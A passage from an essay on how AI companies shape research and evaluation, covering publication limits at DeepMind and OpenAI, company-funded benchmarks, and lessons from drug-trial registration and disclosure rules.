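Epoch chooses notable models by hand, looking for record scores, historical importance or many citations. A small model that a university trained to test an idea would rarely qualify, so the count measures who builds prominent models rather than who does AI research. Universities still produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% for companies.

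Companies' papers have had more influence than that share suggests. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites an earlier finding that papers with a company author receive about twice as many citations as others. But Stanford HAI counted only 6 company papers among the 100 most-cited of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. The real drop is probably smaller. The count of six evidently leaves out papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations. Even so, companies now build a larger share of the leading models while writing fewer of the most-cited papers by themselves, and one likely reason is that they have become less willing to publish.

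### What company researchers may publish

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. "Strategic" papers faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the Transformer, the Google design on which OpenAI built GPT.

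An embargo delays the published record without making it wrong, but another allegation is more serious. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If a company publishes only its favourable comparisons, readers will get a false picture even if every paper is accurate. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

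There is no public sign that DeepMind has relaxed the rules, and some researchers have left. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki thinks the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither company is known for letting its staff publish freely. The staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned money, low morale and shares in companies about to go public, and these reasons explain those moves better.

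By November 2026, the argument had moved from what staff could publish to what they could say at all. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report on a clause that forbids DeepMind employees to disparage the company. Many had signed it as a condition of their job, and dozens joined a discussion group about it. Google may never enforce the clause. British law protects people who report crimes or dangers to health, whatever their contract says, but that protection would not obviously cover an employee who told reporters that a benchmark score was misleading.

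OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. WIRED reported in late 2025 that the company had become hesitant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. The report relied on four anonymous sources, and OpenAI said it had only widened the economic research team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left that September. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

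Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom had fallen out with their employer. They are good evidence that such disputes happen, but they are little help in estimating how many results the companies have suppressed, because outsiders can't count papers that were never published.

Some researchers don't want companies to publish more. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in a Science news story quoted by Roughly Daily that AI research may bring dangerous models sooner, whether or not companies publish it.

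### Closed models in academic papers

Michaelov and colleagues cite several surveys that found the use of closed models in research to be common and often growing. In one of these, from 2024, Simone Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 papers that had used OpenAI's models. They estimated that in roughly a year, researchers had sent the models about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks under terms that let OpenAI train on the data. By testing the models, researchers may therefore have spoiled benchmarks that others planned to use later.

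Researchers also use closed models to measure other things. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choice between two chatbot answers matched people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. A model is much cheaper than a panel of human judges, and the practice spread quickly. But the versioning problem also applies to these measurements, including those in Türkoğlu's study of release reports, which relied on closed models to classify the claims.

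Open-weight models avoid that problem, but most of the popular ones also come from companies. Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew their 258 papers from work on eight families of open models. Seven of the families came from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral or Microsoft, and the eighth, Falcon, came from the United Arab Emirates. Nearly 90% of the papers had an author at a university, and about half had one at a company. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, accounted for 49 of the papers.

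Miller and colleagues chose the model families partly for their popularity and then looked at highly cited papers, so the sample can't show what share of all research relies on company models. But if companies stopped releasing weights, academics could do little more than prompt the models.

Conferences have made only small adjustments. Rogers's rule about closed baselines is now partly policy at ACL Rolling Review, which instructs reviewers to ask for a comparison with a closed model only if the comparison bears directly on the paper's claims. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed models.

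NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with their papers. It began in 2019 as a list of questions about reproducibility, alongside a new policy encouraging authors to share code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half the year before to about three-quarters. The checklist now also covers statistical error and computing resources, and authors may answer "no" if they explain why. For closed models, it requires only that other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. For an OpenAI model, an account with the company would usually meet that requirement, but only until the company retires the model.

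A doctoral student who submits a paper to NeurIPS has to say whether the results include error bars. This requirement doesn't apply to OpenAI's system cards, which the company publishes without submitting them to the conference. The student's paper may still use a card's scores as baselines, and reviewers will concentrate on the new method and seldom investigate a score copied from elsewhere.

Unreviewed work is common throughout the field. According to Stanford HAI, repositories such as preprint servers accounted for about 62,500 AI publications in 2024, and conferences accounted for about 62,000. Unlike system cards, many of those preprints will later pass peer review.

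### Who pays for the tests

Benchmark makers need money, access to models, or both, and AI companies can supply them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and its contract with Epoch AI prevented Epoch from disclosing this until about the time OpenAI announced its record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the questions did not know who was paying. Chatbot Arena began as a university project, but in 2025 it became a company, raised $100 million and began selling evaluation services to the developers it ranks. That same year, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which had helped create the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam a few months earlier.

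The figures on industry's dominance come from the AI Index, whose supporting partners include Google and OpenAI, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarizes the report. The Index still criticizes both companies by name for withholding basic facts about their models, so their support doesn't seem to have made it much less critical of them.

Companies can have more influence over evaluators through access than through money, because an evaluator can look for another donor but can't get GPT-6.2's internal records from anyone else. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. Reuters found that both companies sought much more control in private talks than these statements suggested. One proposal would have company employees observe evaluators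 as they work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. That rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder for the few people with the skills for this work to compare companies.

None of these arrangements proves that a particular score is wrong, and FrontierMath shows how hard it is to tell. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the questions. When Epoch tested the public version the following April, it scored about 10%. The public version was not the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing per question in its own test, and Epoch had changed the set of questions. OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a less generous setup. A reader who remembered only the 25% would have been badly misled, even though OpenAI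 may have reported every number accurately.

### What is known about bias

Existing studies mostly measure companies' influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by Big Tech receive more citations than other AI papers, tend to cite one another, and favour recent work. Industry-funded papers' share of the total has fallen by about 14% since 2020, while other researchers have engaged with them more. A company's paper might attract citations because it is better, the company publicized it, or it came with useful software. These papers might favour recent work because their subjects change quickly. The study doesn't show that funding changed any paper's results.

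To detect that, researchers would have to compare companies' and independent testers' findings on the same question. The Evaluation Cards database includes some models with scores from both the developer and an outsider on the same benchmark. But the test setups are mostly unknown, so a gap between the scores could come from honest differences in method.

The best direct evidence of selection is still the private testing on Chatbot Arena, which shows how bias could enter and that companies used the opportunity. Readers can't work out from it how much to discount the scores in a system card. Such estimates exist for drug trials because researchers have spent decades comparing company-funded studies with others.

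### The comparison with drug trials

Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers in 2017 for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. They found that company-funded studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). At these ratios, if half of other studies reported favourable results and half reached favourable conclusions, the figures for company-funded studies would be about 64% and 67%.

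The company-funded drug studies did about as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But a study can follow all the ordinary rules and still compare a drug with too low a dose of its rival, so a checklist may not solve the problem in AI.

In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-funded studies. Olanzapine tended to beat risperidone when olanzapine's maker paid for the trial, and to lose when risperidone's maker did. Companies may pay for trials only when they expect a drug to work, but that can't explain why the winner changed with the sponsor. The drugs were the same, so the difference had to come from how the companies designed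 or reported the trials.

Selective publication has an even clearer effect. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had received the results of all 74 registered trials.

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
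| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Turner and colleagues could discover this only because a public body held the complete record and had released its reviews.

In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish a trial unless its sponsor had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began after 1 July 2005. A 2007 US law then required sponsors of many trials to post their results as well, normally within a year of collecting the main data.

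Registration may have made a large difference. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers in the later trials had to name that measure in advance, so they couldn't pick one afterwards because it gave a better result. Other things had changed too, such as the quality of the standard treatment that new drugs had to beat. Because these trials were publicly funded, the findings suggest that companies aren't the only ones who need such a rule.

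The law requiring sponsors to report results worked less well. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found in 2020 that sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% in total, including late reports. Industry complied more often than universities. The government could have imposed large fines but had not fined anyone.

The rules don't cover every health company either. Healthcare Dive describes a study of highly valued health startups which found that two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, had written almost half of the startups' 425 papers. Some of the others had little published research, yet investors had valued them in the billions.

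### Which remedies carry over

| Rule in medicine | Version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register a trial and its main measure before it starts | Register the tests, setup and worrying results before testing | The company can try the test privately first |
| Post the results, good or bad | Publish every registered score | Somebody has to enforce it |
| Give a regulator the full data | Give an official body the answers and scoring for each question | The public benefits only if the body can publish its findings |
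| Say who paid | Disclose money, free tokens and early access | Readers learn of the influence, but it remains |

Funding disclosure is the easiest practice to copy, and NeurIPS already requires it. In AI, disclosure has to include free use of models, which may be worth more to a small laboratory than a grant.

Registration is harder for AI benchmarks than for drug trials. A drug company can't secretly run a large trial before registering it, because hundreds of patients and doctors would know. An AI company can run a benchmark quickly and privately, and Chandra and colleagues' physics test cost only $116. A company could run 50 benchmarks, register the ten on which its model did best, and then repeat them in public. Registration would therefore work best for tests where an independent body holds the questions and runs the test itself. The company would have to commit to a model version and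 a setup before seeing its score, and the body would publish the result whatever it was.

Medicine's rules also depend on two conditions that AI lacks. A drug company can reveal its molecule because a patent stops rivals from selling it, while AI companies protect their training methods mainly by keeping them secret. A drug company also can't sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed its trials, so it must produce evidence. California's proposal for mandatory testing would be a step towards the second condition. Until such a law passes, journals and conferences could still follow the medical journal editors of 2004 by refusing to print a closed model's score as an established result unless the test setup is public and someone independent has reproduced the score. The editors succeeded because drug companies wanted to publish in their journals. AI companies need conferences much less, though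 they do like researchers to cite their scores.

### What only companies can afford, and what customers can test

Industry's defenders can reply that much of this research would not exist without companies. Suppose a university laboratory owns eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and gets 40% of their top speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second each. Training GPT-3 would take it

(3.15 × 10²³) / (8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 9.8 × 10⁷ seconds,

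or about three years. At Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, GPT-4 would take about 200 years. Nobody could have learned how models of that size behave without a company, or a government, paying for one.

This argument supports letting companies do the research, but it is a weak reason to accept their results unchecked. Physicists also need machines that no university can afford, and the laboratories that own those machines publish their methods. DeepMind published AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2021 and released the code. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used it, Sherwood News reports. By August 2026, though, 13 of the paper's 29 named authors had left, according to Nolan, and DeepMind had moved most of the original team to other work. AlphaFold2 shows that a company can publish its methods when it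 isn't selling the result to millions of subscribers, but doing so may be harder with Gemini.

Universities can also do useful work with fewer resources. OLMo 3.1 Think, a fully open model with 32 billion parameters, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI, although it came from a well-funded nonprofit rather than a university. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, is urging academics to publish more open research as the leading companies publish less, according to The Information. Ahmed and colleagues had the more modest aim of giving universities enough computing power, data and staff to audit companies' models or build alternatives in the public interest, without seeking any particular share of AI research for them.

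Commercial use also tests a company's claims about its model, in some ways more rigorously than peer review. If a company exaggerates how well its model writes software, programmers will notice within days and can switch to a rival. Millions of people also try a far wider range of tasks than any benchmark contains. METR relied partly on this kind of evidence in its March review of Opus 4.6.

Customers notice frequent, obvious failures but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A customer who has 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once, and may not recognize it. A company that handles 100 million conversations would have about 10,000 cases in its records, so it is best placed to measure the problem but also has a reason not to disclose it. Sales also can't show why a model works, because customers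 may be happy with a model even if its developer is wrong about which new training method improved it.

Drug sales have the same weakness when used as a test of safety. About 80 million people had taken Merck's painkiller Vioxx by the time the company withdrew it in September 2004. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so a doctor who saw a few extra cases had no way to connect them with the drug. The decisive evidence came from a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo, in which patients on the drug had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Merck paid for the trial, but it had chosen the comparison in advance, and an outside safety board monitored the results and recommended stopping early, so Merck could not quietly leave the results out.
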